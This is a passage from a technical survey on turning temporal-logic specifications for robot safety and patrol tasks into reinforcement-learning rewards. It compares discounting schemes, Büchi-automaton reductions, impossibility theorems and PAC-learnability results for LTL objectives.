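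Discounting does not change the ranking of policies here if all episodes have the same length $H$, because every successful run earns $\gamma^H$ and the expected return is $\gamma^H\Pr_\pi(\varphi)$. It does shrink the differences in return between policies. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=100$, a gain of 0.05 in return corresponds to a gain of about 0.14 in probability, which matters to anyone who decides in advance that gains below 0.05 are negligible.

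Episodes often stop early, however, once the agent has succeeded or can no longer succeed. If the episode ends at step $T\le H$ and $A$ is the event that the agent succeeds, the expected return is $\mathbb E_\pi[\gamma^T\mathbf 1[A]]$, which favours quick successes and lies between $\gamma^H\Pr_\pi(A)$ and $\Pr_\pi(A)$. Adalat and colleagues show that the return understates the probability by at most $\xi$ if

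$$\gamma\ge(1-\xi)^{1/H}.$$

For episodes of up to 100 steps and $\xi=0.01$, this requires a discount factor of about 0.9999. The bound also implies that a policy that maximizes the return has a satisfaction probability within $\xi$ of the best, because its return is at least that of the policy most likely to satisfy the specification, and that policy's return is at most $\xi$ below the best probability. The designer needs only $H$ to set $\gamma$. But the return can still rank two policies in the wrong order if their satisfaction probabilities differ by less than $\xi$.

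For a pure safety rule, this problem is easily avoided by ending an episode early only when the agent breaks the rule, and giving a reward of 1 for completing the episode. Every rewarded run then lasts exactly $H$ steps, so the expected return is $\gamma^H$ times the satisfaction probability at any discount factor. In the example of late and early failure, the discounted first-violation penalty favoured policy B, which breaks the rule at step 10 with probability 0.2, over policy A, which breaks it at step 1 with probability 0.1. With the completion reward and a ten-step episode, A's expected return is $0.9\gamma^{10}$ and B's is $0.8\gamma^{10}$, so A ranks higher whatever $\gamma$ is. However, the learner receives no reward until the episode ends, and Adalat and colleagues describe such rewards as sparse and less suited to long tasks.

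### Discounting as a random stopping time

If the designer does discount a first-violation penalty, the return is still a violation probability, but over a random number of steps. Chatterjee and colleagues noted that a discounted reward matches an undiscounted one in a process that can stop at random. Wagener and colleagues prove the identity behind this. Let $U_h$ be the expected undiscounted sum of the rewards from step 0 to step $h$. Then

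$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,U_h.$$

The two sides are equal because the reward at step $t$ is part of $U_h$ for every $h\ge t$, so its total weight on the right is $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^t+\gamma^{t+1}+\cdots)=\gamma^t$, the same as on the left. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ are positive and add up to 1. Each is the probability that $h$ is the last step of a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. The average value of $h$ is 9 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$.

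For the first-violation penalty, $U_h$ is minus the probability of a violation by step $h$. The discounted return is therefore minus the probability that the agent breaks the rule before the process stops.

Wagener and colleagues use this to turn a chance constraint into an exactly equivalent expected-cost constraint. They average the probabilities of staying safe over each horizon, using the weights above, and require the average to be at least $1-\delta$. This is the same as requiring a discounted expected cost of at most $\delta$. However, the average gives most of its weight to short horizons. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot with a hazard of 0.0001 per step has a discounted violation probability of 0.0099 and so meets a limit of 0.01, but its probability of a violation within 1,000 steps is 0.095.

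The identity also explains the threshold at which policies A and B change places. A has the better return when $0.1\gamma<0.2\gamma^{10}$, which means

$$\gamma^9>0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\gamma>0.5^{1/9}\approx 0.926.$$

Above this value, the random horizon is usually long enough to include B's late failures, and the two objectives agree. More generally, if one policy fails with probability $p_A$ and the other fails $d$ steps later with a higher probability $p_B$, the objectives agree when $\gamma^d>p_A/p_B$. If B failed 100 steps later instead of nine, the threshold for $\gamma$ would be 0.993. If the delay stayed at nine steps but A failed with probability 0.19, the threshold would be 0.994.

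In any one finite product MDP, maximizing discounted return also minimizes the violation probability once the discount factor $\gamma$ is above some threshold below 1. Such a model has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and they include an optimal policy for each objective. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, each policy's discounted penalty approaches its violation probability. Once every penalty is close enough, no policy with more than the minimum violation probability can have the best return. But the designer can't compute the threshold without knowing how late the failures come and how far apart the violation probabilities are, and Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted translation works for every model.

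### Goals that no finite run completes

A robot that must patrol between two zones forever never finishes, so there is no step at which to reward it for success. It may also fail by stopping, without breaking a visible rule. Designers handle such goals with Büchi automata, which read infinite runs and mark some of their states as accepting. A run satisfies the specification if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

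A deterministic Büchi automaton can't express every LTL rule. For example, it can't express "eventually stay on the charger forever", because that would require predicting when the robot will begin to stay for good. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) instead uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which may guess at first but are deterministic after reaching an accepting state. In the product MDP of Bozkurt and colleagues, the guess becomes an extra action. The robot takes this action to declare that it will stay on the charger from now on, and the automaton moves to a part in which leaving the charger even once makes the run fail. If the guess was wrong, the learner can guess differently in the next episode.

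In a finite product MDP, a robot that follows a memoryless policy eventually enters, with probability 1, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. The satisfaction probability is the probability that this set contains an accepting state, and it doesn't depend on how often the robot visits that state. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with two policies. One is certain to accept every ten steps, while the other fails altogether with probability 0.5 and otherwise accepts at every step. The first is better because it satisfies the specification with probability 1 rather than 0.5.

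A plain reward of 1 per accepting visit gets this wrong, as the patrol example showed, and the risk can be small enough to go unnoticed. In the version in *DeepLTL*, the certain action $a$ leads to a loop that accepts every second step. The risky action $b$ has a 0.01 chance of leading to a dead end and otherwise leads to a loop that accepts at every step. At $\gamma=0.99$ the returns are about 50 for $a$ and 99 for $b$. The learner chooses $b$ at every discount factor above about 0.01, and as the discount factor approaches 1, the return from $b$ rises towards 1.98 times the return from $a$. A higher discount factor helps with late failures under the first-violation penalty, which can never exceed 1 in total, but it does not help here, because the total reward for accepting visits keeps growing with the horizon and grows faster in the loop that accepts more often.

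*DeepLTL* uses this plain discounted reward anyway to get agents that finish tasks quickly, accepting that the resulting policy may not be the one most likely to satisfy the rule. That choice is defensible for a task like "reach the blue zone", but harder to defend when the dead end is a violated safety rule.

The earlier scheme of Sadigh and colleagues, which uses positive and negative rewards, has a different weakness. Hahn and colleagues show that it can miss the optimal policy. The automata in the scheme can list several ways to satisfy a rule, each with its own states to keep visiting forever and states to eventually stop visiting, and the scheme makes a separate reward function for each way. Suppose chance decides, after the robot's first move, which of two ways remains open. A policy that handles both outcomes is certain to satisfy the rule, but each reward function gives the learner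 no incentive to handle the other outcome well.

### Paying out a fixed total

The known repairs all use the same idea, though their descriptions look quite different. The designer limits the total reward for a run to 1, and each accepting visit gives a small fraction of what remains. A run with infinitely many accepting visits receives the full 1, however slowly the visits come, and a run with only finitely many receives less.

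Hahn and colleagues do this with chance instead of payments. They reduce the problem to reaching a target, which is the simplest kind of goal. As Bozkurt and colleagues summarize the construction, it adds a terminal state and lets the agent jump there, with a small probability, whenever it is in an accepting state. Write $1-\zeta$ for the probability of a jump. A run that would visit accepting states $k$ times reaches the terminal state with probability $1-\zeta^k$, and a run that would visit them infinitely often reaches it with probability 1. For a policy with satisfaction probability $p$, the chance of reaching the terminal state is therefore

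$$p+(1-p)\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[1-\zeta^k\,\big|\,\rho\not\models\varphi\big].$$

In the $a$-or-$b$ example, action $a$ now scores 1 and action $b$ scores 0.99, if the path to the dead end contains no accepting states. The speed of the loops no longer affects the scores.

The second term of the formula is an error that can only raise a policy's score above its true probability. It comes from runs that make some accepting visits and then fail. Suppose patrol policy A satisfies the rule with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck at once, while patrol policy B satisfies it with probability 0.8 and otherwise completes 20 accepting rounds before it gets stuck. With $\zeta=0.95$, B scores $0.8+0.2\,(1-0.95^{20})\approx 0.93$, which is higher than A's 0.9. With $\zeta=0.99$, B scores about 0.84, which is lower. The ranking is correct once $\zeta$ exceeds about 0.966. How large $\zeta$ must be depends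 on how many accepting visits a failing run can make and on how far apart the policies' probabilities are, and both depend on the transition probabilities.

Eventual discounting, as Voloshin and colleagues call their remedy of discounting only at accepting visits, arrives at the same score without a terminal state. Successive visits earn $1,\gamma,\gamma^2$ and so on, and after multiplication by $1-\gamma$ a run with $k$ visits has a return of $1-\gamma^k$. This is the formula above with $\gamma$ in place of $\zeta$. (The version in *DeepLTL* counts the current visit too, which multiplies every return by $\gamma$ and leaves the ranking alone.)

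For this method there is a bound on the loss. Let $O_\pi$ be the expected number of accepting visits in runs that fail under policy $\pi$. As *DeepLTL* states the result, which it extends from one rule to a random choice among many, the policy with the best return falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

$$2\log\!\big(\tfrac1\gamma\big)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi.$$

If doomed runs make at most 20 accepting visits on average, a discount factor of 0.999 keeps the loss below about 0.04. The factor of 2 in this bound comes from a proof that allows for errors in both directions. When the first visit has weight 1, the return can only overestimate the probability, so the bound can be halved to about 0.02.

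The supremum can be infinite. If a robot can leave an accepting loop for a dead end, a policy that leaves with a tiny probability on each round makes a huge number of accepting visits before it fails. Lowering that probability raises $O_\pi$ without limit, which makes the bound useless. In a finite model, one can restrict the supremum to deterministic memoryless policies, since they include an optimal policy for each objective. The bound is then finite, but the designer still has to know or guess it.

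Eventual discounting also does not reward speed. For "eventually recharge", a robot that reaches the charger in five steps earns the same return as one that takes five thousand, which is why *DeepLTL* discounts every step instead.

### Two discount factors

Without discounting between accepting visits, the learner faces the problem that Q-learning had with the undiscounted penalty, because wrong estimates can confirm each other around a loop. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore discount at every step but at two different rates. In an accepting state the agent receives $1-\gamma_B$, and the algorithm multiplies everything later by $\gamma_B$. In any other state the agent receives nothing, and the algorithm multiplies everything later by $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the expected return of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability, on condition that

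$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B(\gamma)}\to 0.$$

For instance, the designer could set $\gamma_B=1-\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, so that $\gamma=0.9999$ goes with $\gamma_B=0.99$.

The condition is there to protect slow loops. Discounting between visits loses part of the total that the run should collect, and the loss is greater when the visits are further apart. In a loop that accepts every second step, the return from an accepting state is $(1-\gamma_B)/(1-\gamma_B\gamma)$. Keep $\gamma_B$ at 0.99 and compare this with the score of 0.99 for the fast, risky action $b$:

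| $\gamma$ | Score of the certain action $a$ | Score of the risky action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9902 | 0.99 |

With equal discount factors, the method fails in the same way as the plain reward. The certain action has the higher value only when $1-\gamma$ is about a hundredth of $1-\gamma_B$. If the slow loop accepted every tenth step, $\gamma$ would have to be even closer to 1.

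The method scores doomed runs with many accepting visits too high unless $\gamma_B$ is near 1, and it scores slow but successful runs too low unless $\gamma$ is much nearer 1 than $\gamma_B$ is. Bozkurt and colleagues assume only that the MDP is finite, and the designer doesn't need to know which transitions are possible. Their theorem concerns the limit as both discount factors approach 1, so it doesn't give the designer specific values to use.

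### How small is small enough?

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, object that earlier work either proves only that suitable parameters exist or gives unnecessarily strict bounds on them. Their product MDP adds a third component, a counter that increases by one at each accepting visit until it reaches a cap. The reward for an accepting visit may depend on the counter but must not exceed a limit $U$. The algorithm discounts by $1-r$ after a reward of $r$ and by $\gamma$ at other steps. If the reward is always $U$, this is the method of Bozkurt and colleagues with $\gamma_B=1-U$.

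The counter lets the designer give small rewards for the first few accepting visits, after which the run may still get stuck, and larger rewards for later ones. Suppose the reward starts at 0, rises by 0.01 per visit and stops rising at 0.1. A run that gets stuck after five accepting visits collects about 0.10 of the total, compared with 0.41 under a constant reward of 0.1. Ignoring the discounting between visits, a run that accepts forever collects the full amount either way.

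Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, states the theorem for finite MDPs: some reward limit $U$ and some discount factor $\gamma$ make every return-optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless also optimal for the satisfaction probability. The proof sketch proposes

$$U=\frac{1}{C_\varnothing},\qquad \gamma=1-\frac{1}{C_\varnothing N+C_{\mathcal F}},$$

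where $C_\varnothing$ is the expected number of accepting visits before the run enters a failing loop, $C_{\mathcal F}$ is the expected number of non-accepting states before it enters a successful loop, and $N$ is the expected number of steps between accepting visits in that loop. If the designer knows the number of states $|S|$ and the smallest positive transition probability $p_{\min}$, the thesis suggests $|S|/p_{\min}$ as an upper bound for the first two numbers and $|S|$ for $N$. For a robot on an 8-by-8 grid with a smallest probability of 0.1, this gives a reward of at most 0.0016 per visit and a discount factor of about 0.99998.

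These suggested bounds fail for some finite MDPs. In a two-state loop where the robot leaves the accepting state at once and returns with probability 0.01 per attempt, accepting visits are 101 steps apart on average, which exceeds the suggested bound of 2. The bound on $C_\varnothing$ also fails. Suppose a robot on a ten-rung ladder moves up one rung with probability one half and otherwise drops back to the ground. It will be on the ground 1,024 times on average before it reaches the top, but the ladder has 11 states including the ground, so the suggested bound is 22. If the ground is accepting and the top is a dead end, the proposed reward is far too large.

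Even with the correct counts, the recipe can fail. Policy B's doomed runs made 20 accepting visits, so the recipe gives $U=0.05$, the setting at which B wrongly beat A. The recipe limits how much reward a doomed run can collect, but it doesn't account for how close the best and second-best policies are, which can't be determined from visit counts. This doesn't affect the theorem, which is only that suitable values exist. In a finite model, a small enough $U$ with $\gamma$ close enough to 1 always works. Shao regards the question of guarantees for continuous states as open, since a run may then need infinitely many steps to settle into a final loop.

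The table sets out what each translation needs. "Gap" means the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best.

| Translation | Rules and models | Parameters | What a sufficient value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-violation penalty, undiscounted | safety properties | none | nothing |
| First-violation penalty, discounted | safety properties, finite MDP | $\gamma$ | delays before failure, gap |
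| Reward at the end, undiscounted (Adalat and colleagues) | any rule on bounded episodes | none | nothing |
| Reward at the end, discounted, with early endings (Adalat and colleagues) | any rule on bounded episodes | $\gamma$ | episode length for a loss of at most $\xi$; also the gap for no loss |
| Jump to a terminal state (Hahn and colleagues) | LTL, finite MDP | $\zeta$ | accepting visits in failing runs, gap |
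| Eventual discounting (Voloshin and colleagues) | LTL | $\gamma$ | accepting visits in failing runs, gap |
| Two discount factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | LTL, finite MDP | $\gamma,\gamma_B$ | the same, and the time to and between accepting visits |
| Counter-based rewards (Shao and Kwiatkowska) | LTL, finite MDP | $U,\gamma$ | the same, and the time to and between accepting visits |

### Averages instead of sums

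A designer can also maximize the long-run average reward per step instead of discounting. For safety properties, this recovers the probability exactly and needs no parameter. If every step before the first violation earns a reward of 1 and every later step earns 0, the expected long-run average equals the probability of never violating the rule, as the example of certain failure showed.

For patrols and other goals that must recur forever, a plain average reward is no better than a plain discounted sum. In Hahn and colleagues' comparison, a reward of 1 per acceptance gives an average of 0.1 to the policy that always succeeds and 0.5 to the policy that fails in half its runs. The average measures how often acceptances occur, but the specification only requires that they never stop.

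The terminal state also works with average reward. If the agent receives 1 for every step it spends in that state and 0 for every other step, its long-run average reward is 1 on runs that reach the state, however late, and 0 on all others. The expected average reward is therefore the probability of reaching the terminal state. Shao and Kwiatkowska describe a version of the reduction that Hahn and colleagues published in 2019 as this kind of translation to average reward. *DeepLTL* lists two further reductions to average reward, by Kazemi and colleagues (2022) and Le and colleagues (2024).

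Averaging in this way removes the need to choose $\gamma$, because a finite delay doesn't change the average over an infinite run, but $\zeta$ still has to be chosen. A patrol robot that completes 20 rounds before it gets stuck still has 20 chances to jump to the terminal state, and a jump on any of them gives it the same average reward as a robot that would have patrolled forever.

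## Proofs of what no reward or learner can guarantee

Most of the translations in the last section have a parameter, such as a discount factor, whose right value depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. In 2021 two groups of researchers found that even cleverer methods mostly can't do without that knowledge when rewards are discounted or when the learner must stop after a fixed number of trials. The main counterexamples have only three or four states.

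### A reward chosen before the probabilities

An optimality-preserving translation has to work for every transition function, so the designer must choose a reward and a discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that there is a set of four states on which every such choice fails for some transition probabilities, even for a specification as simple as "eventually reach the target".

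Their example can be restated as a robot choosing between driving straight to a charger and entering a waiting room. The direct route succeeds with probability $p_1$ and otherwise ends in a ditch. At each step in the waiting room, the robot stays with probability $p_3$ and otherwise moves on to the charger.

Suppose first that $p_1=p_3=1$. The robot always reaches the charger by the direct route and never from the waiting room, so a correct reward must give the direct route the higher return, by some margin $\varepsilon$. Now suppose the robot leaves the waiting room with a tiny probability at each step. It then reaches the charger with probability 1, but usually so late that discounting removes nearly all the effect on its return. Suppose also that the direct route occasionally fails, but rarely enough to keep most of the margin. The direct route still has the higher return, although its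 satisfaction probability is now below 1 and the waiting room's is exactly 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99. A direct route that succeeds with probability 0.95 has an expected return of 0.94, while a waiting room with an exit probability of 0.01 per step has an expected return of about 0.49. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 fixes this case, because the waiting room's expected return rises to 0.99. But if the exit probability is one in a million, that return is still only 0.01. A high enough discount factor therefore exists for every finite model, but no single value works for all of them.

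Giving the reward memory doesn't help, because the proof covers reward machines (reward functions with a finite internal state) and even rewards that depend on the whole history.

Alur and colleagues say that the proof adapts easily to safety. For instance, one action might violate the rule at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise keep it forever, while another leads to a state with a 0.00001 chance of violation at each step. The satisfaction probabilities are 0.05 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first-violation penalty gives expected returns of about $-0.94$ and $-0.001$, so maximizing expected return selects the second action. Many designers would make the same choice. The theorem rules out a discounted reward that always agrees with the satisfaction probability, but it doesn't establish which of the two a designer should prefer when they disagree.

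Long-run average rewards avoid this problem for reachability and safety, but a plain average already failed for patrols. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels, and so is the same for every MDP, can handle the rule that $b$ must occur infinitely often. Such a machine must give a higher average to runs where $b$ holds at every step than to runs where $b$ has stopped. A run where $b$ occurs once every million steps also satisfies the rule, but its average can be almost the same as if $b$ had stopped. Maximizing the expected average will therefore favor a gamble that yields $b$ at every step with probability slightly below 1 over a guaranteed run in which $b$ is rare.

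### Near-optimal policies and slightly wrong models

So far the designer has had to leave the MDP unchanged. Alur and colleagues also consider sampling-based reductions, which let the designer change the MDP as long as a program can simulate the new one by running the old one, without knowing the old one's transition probabilities. The product MDP qualifies because the program only has to look up the next automaton state. Adding Hahn and colleagues' terminal state also qualifies because the program can decide at random whether to jump to it. In a step-wise reduction, each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the old.

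A learning algorithm run on the new MDP usually stops with a policy that is only close to optimal, and a reduction that preserves optimality guarantees nothing about such a policy. Alur and colleagues therefore define a robust reduction as one in which near-optimal policies map to near-optimal policies. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the satisfaction probability, there must be a tolerance $\varepsilon'>0$ in the return such that any policy within $\varepsilon'$ of the best return corresponds to one within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability.

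Safety rules make this difficult because, as the example of certain failure showed, any positive hazard cuts the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. The table compares this jump with the discounted value and with what a learner would see. The discounted value is the expected discounted number of safe steps multiplied by $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma=0.99$, so a run that stays safe forever scores 1.

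| Hazard $h$ per step | Probability of staying safe forever | Discounted value | Probability of no failure in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | almost 0 |

Between the first two rows, the discounted value falls by only 0.0001, and ten thousand trials would almost never reveal the difference.

The jump can also cause a planner to choose a bad policy when its model is slightly wrong. Suppose a robot can wait in its bay or dash across a busy aisle. In reality, waiting is always safe and dashing always ends in a collision. Every probability in the planner's model is within 0.00001 of the true value, but the model gives waiting a 0.00001 chance of failure per step and dashing a 0.00001 chance of reaching a place where the robot is safe forever. In this model, a robot that always waits is certain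 to fail eventually, so the planner maximizes the satisfaction probability by dashing at once. In reality, dashing has a satisfaction probability of 0 and waiting has a satisfaction probability of 1. A discounted penalty on the first violation would select waiting in both the true model and the planner's.

Alur and colleagues adapt a pair of models like this from work by Littman and others, and use it to prove that such reversals can happen however small the errors are. They then show that no robust step-wise reduction from safety to discounted reward exists. If one did, it would treat the real model and the planner's model identically, because it never uses the transition probabilities, and the two new MDPs it produced would also differ only slightly. Slight differences between MDPs barely change discounted returns, so the best policy for the planner's new MDP would be nearly the best for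 the new MDP built from the real model. Robustness would then make the corresponding policy in the original model, which is the dash, nearly optimal in reality, and it is not.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, take the framework to rule out any reduction from reachability to discounted reward, but the proofs cover only translations that leave the MDP unchanged and robust reductions that use a bounded number of old steps per new step. A reduction that preserves optimality without being robust could still exist.

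Neither theorem covers the undiscounted first-violation penalty either. For every policy, the penalty's expected return is the negative of the violation probability, so a policy is near-optimal for this reward exactly when it is near-optimal for the specification. But the expected return has the same jump as the satisfaction probability, so it is just as hard to learn.

### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

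Researchers often state a learner's guarantees in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After some number of samples $N$, the learner must output a policy that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the rule, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

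Alur and colleagues prove that no such guarantee can exist for safety rules. Suppose a robot can stay in its first room forever or move to a second room and stay there. One room is safe and the other has a probability $h$ of failure at each step, but the learner doesn't know which is which. If the learner never sees a failure, its samples look the same whichever room is safe.

No fixed number of samples can guarantee a near-optimal policy. With a hazard of one in 20 million, there is a 95 percent chance that a million samples contain no failure, and the learner then has to guess which room is hazardous. No policy is near-optimal in both cases, because one that stays in the first room forever with high probability will fail with high probability if that room is the hazardous one. The same argument applies to a billion samples if the hazard is made smaller.

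The formal proof counts slightly differently. The algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and at most $N$ of these may be bad, so at least $N+1$ of the first $2N+1$ must be good in whichever case the algorithm faces. No policy is good in both cases, so the same outputs can't meet this requirement for both. But if the hazard is small enough, the algorithm will very probably see nothing that would make its outputs differ between the cases.

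### Which rules a learner can master

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some number $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Three deliveries before noon" is finitary, but "never touch lava" isn't, because a run that has been safe for a million steps can still break the rule. A rule with a deadline may also fail to be finitary. In Seaquest, the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, but on an endless run it can always pick up another diver, so no fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the run satisfies the rule.

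Each model in their simplest pair has three states. At the start, one action leads to a goal with probability $p$ and the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$; otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two models differ only in which action leads where, and the specification is "eventually reach the goal". For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two models add up to 1, because every run eventually leaves the start and the action that succeeds in one model fails in the other. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both models, so every policy falls short of the best by at least one half in at least one of them.

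A learner therefore has to see the agent leave the start at least once. For a failure probability $\delta$ below one half, this requires

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

At $\delta=0.05$ this is 2,302 samples for $p=0.001$ and about 2.3 million for $p=0.000001$. The bound grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It applies even to a learner that can sample any state and action on request.

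To extend the bound to every other non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues look for a run whose verdict can still change however long the run has repeated the same pattern. For the lava rule, this could be a run that stays on dry ground, since the agent can always step into lava later. They label the states of a slightly larger pair of models with the steps of such a run and of its possible continuations. Satisfying the formula in these models is the same problem as reaching the goal. This proof covers each non-finitary formula separately, whereas Alur and colleagues' proof shows only that some safety rule is unlearnable.

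For the other direction, they give a reward of 1 when the formula's automaton accepts, much as Adalat and colleagues do. For a finitary formula, acceptance is determined within $H$ steps, so a PAC algorithm for finite-horizon returns is enough. Their sample bound has terms in $H^3$ and $H^4$ and grows with the size of the automaton, which is doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case.

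Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing methods, which combined five reward schemes with three learning algorithms. The schemes included those of Sadigh and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues. Yang and colleagues lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 on a three-state model and measured how many samples each method needed to have a 0.9 chance of finding a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number rose steeply as $p$ fell, and tests on a grid world led to the same conclusion. They call the growth exponential, though their lower bound grows only roughly in proportion to $1/p$. The proof already covers all algorithms, but the experiments show that the difficulty appears in methods people use, at probabilities that aren't especially small.

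### What the ways around the proofs give up

The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every environment and every tolerance over an infinite run. Each known way around them relaxes at least one of these requirements.

The simplest way to remove the jump is to set a finite horizon. A hazard of one in a million per step then gives a 0.999 probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps. But the designer has to choose the horizon, and the rule no longer covers anything after it. Rules about what must keep happening also lose their meaning. In their 2023 work on discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues point out that on a finite run, "$p$ again and again" and "eventually $p$ for good" both mean only that $p$ holds at the last step.

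The learner can instead start with a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. If the bound is 0.01, each hazard is either zero or at least 0.01. In the second case, the chance of seeing no failure in 459 trials is less than 1 percent, so a learner that sees none can be fairly confident that the state is safe. But someone has to vouch for the bound, which is a lot to ask in safety work, where the failures that matter may be so rare that nobody has seen them. Other methods assume knowledge of which transitions are possible, or of how long the system takes to settle into a steady state. A method by Ashok and colleagues also relies on a lower bound on the transition probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee a particular tolerance. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method stops when its time budget runs out and reports the $\varepsilon$ it has reached. That $\varepsilon$ can be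 1, in which case the result gives no information about the policy.

#### Discounting the logic

Discounted LTL changes the specification itself by giving each temporal operator a discount factor below 1 and defining "and" as the smaller of two values. Alur and colleagues prove that every formula in this logic has a PAC algorithm, because nothing that happens after step $T$ can change a formula's value by more than about $\lambda^T$, where $\lambda$ is the largest discount factor in the formula. For a tolerance of 0.05 and $\lambda=0.99$, the learner can ignore everything after step 299. However, the algorithm in their proof is impossible to run in practice because it stores the whole history of labels in the state, and even a single proposition gives $2^{299}$ possible histories of that length.

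Mixing discount factors also means that the best policy may need unlimited memory. In Alur and colleagues' example, the agent leaves its initial state at a random time, then chooses how long to stay in a second state before going to a third. The formula rewards an early and long stay in the second state, but also an early arrival in the third. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 74 steps if the agent spent one step in the initial state, 127 if it spent ten, and 475 if it spent fifty. The agent has to remember the first delay exactly, and that delay has no upper limit.

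If all operators share one discount factor, there is a reward machine with finite memory whose discounted sum equals the formula's value on every run. For "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$", which takes the larger of the two values, it runs the reward machines for both parts and tracks the difference between their totals. Once one part leads by more than the other could still make up, the combined machine drops the trailing part. The combined machine reproduces the discounted value, not the satisfaction probability, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier theorem.

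The designer loses a clear interpretation of the score. With $\lambda=0.99$, "always safe" has an expected value of 0.99 if one run in a hundred fails immediately and the rest never fail, and about the same value if every run fails at around step 460.

#### Convergence without a date

A learner can also keep the original rule and guarantee only that it will eventually get it right. Palasamudram and colleagues do this for reachability by replacing the missing lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities with a sequence of guesses. At stage $k$ the algorithm assumes that the bound is $2^{-k}$, and also uses $2^{-k}$ as its tolerance and its permitted failure probability. It estimates the transition probabilities from simulations, computes upper and lower bounds on the chance of reaching the target from each state, and outputs a policy.

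After finitely many stages the guess is correct, and every later stage has a PAC guarantee. A finite model has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any near-optimal policy of this kind is exactly optimal. The permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies.

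The algorithm can't detect when that has happened, because the stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the gap, but for four states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, it is about $6\times 10^{-24}$, and the tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 78. Their conservative estimate of the simulations needed at that stage exceeds $10^{95}$. On nine standard benchmarks, with some practical adjustments to the algorithm, the quality of the policies settled much earlier, at stage 2 in the median case. On one of these, the dining philosophers problem, the computed bounds began to converge only around stage 16, long after the algorithm had found a good policy, so until then there was no evidence that the policy was good.

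Palasamudram and colleagues also argue that an algorithm for reachability yields one for all of LTL. In a finite model, the best satisfaction probability equals the best chance of reaching the states from which the agent can satisfy the rule with certainty. These states depend only on which transitions are possible. For a safety rule, though, finding them means distinguishing a hazard probability of zero from one in a million, so a learner would have to make this distinction in the limit too.

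### Open problems from 2021

Alur and colleagues ended with four open problems, the last of which was whether any learning algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL rules. At least that problem now has an answer. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and colleagues (2024) with the first such algorithm. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, it converts the rule to a long-run average reward and solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. It guarantees that the satisfaction probability approaches the best possible value, but not that the policies ever become exactly optimal.

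The first two problems concern the conversion. One is to find an optimality-preserving translation from LTL to a reward machine with long-run averages, where the MDP stays unchanged but the machine may depend on its states. In the other, the translation may change the MDP and use either kind of reward, but it may not depend on the transition probabilities. Le and colleagues' conversion is directly relevant to both, and it would settle the second if it preserves optimality without a model-dependent parameter.

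The third question is whether a robust reduction to discounted reward becomes possible when one step of the new MDP may use an unlimited number of steps of the old one. Palasamudram and colleagues mention no such reduction in their review of earlier work. Alur and colleagues warn that even if one exists, there might be no limit on how long a single step takes to simulate.

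## Bounds between chance constraints and expected-cost constraints

Designers often limit the risk over a fixed number of steps and maximize the task reward within that limit, rather than minimize the probability of a violation. They can write the limit as a chance constraint (at most one run in ten enters an unsafe state) or as an expected-cost constraint (a run contains at most 0.1 unsafe steps on average). The most widely used safe RL algorithms work with expected costs, so a designer who wants to limit the probability of a violation needs to know what a limit on the average number of unsafe steps guarantees about that probability.

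### From a count to a probability

Let a run have states $s_0,\ldots,s_T$, and let $N$ be the number of unsafe ones. In a run with a violation, $N$ lies between 1 and $T+1$, and in every other run it is 0. Averaging over runs gives

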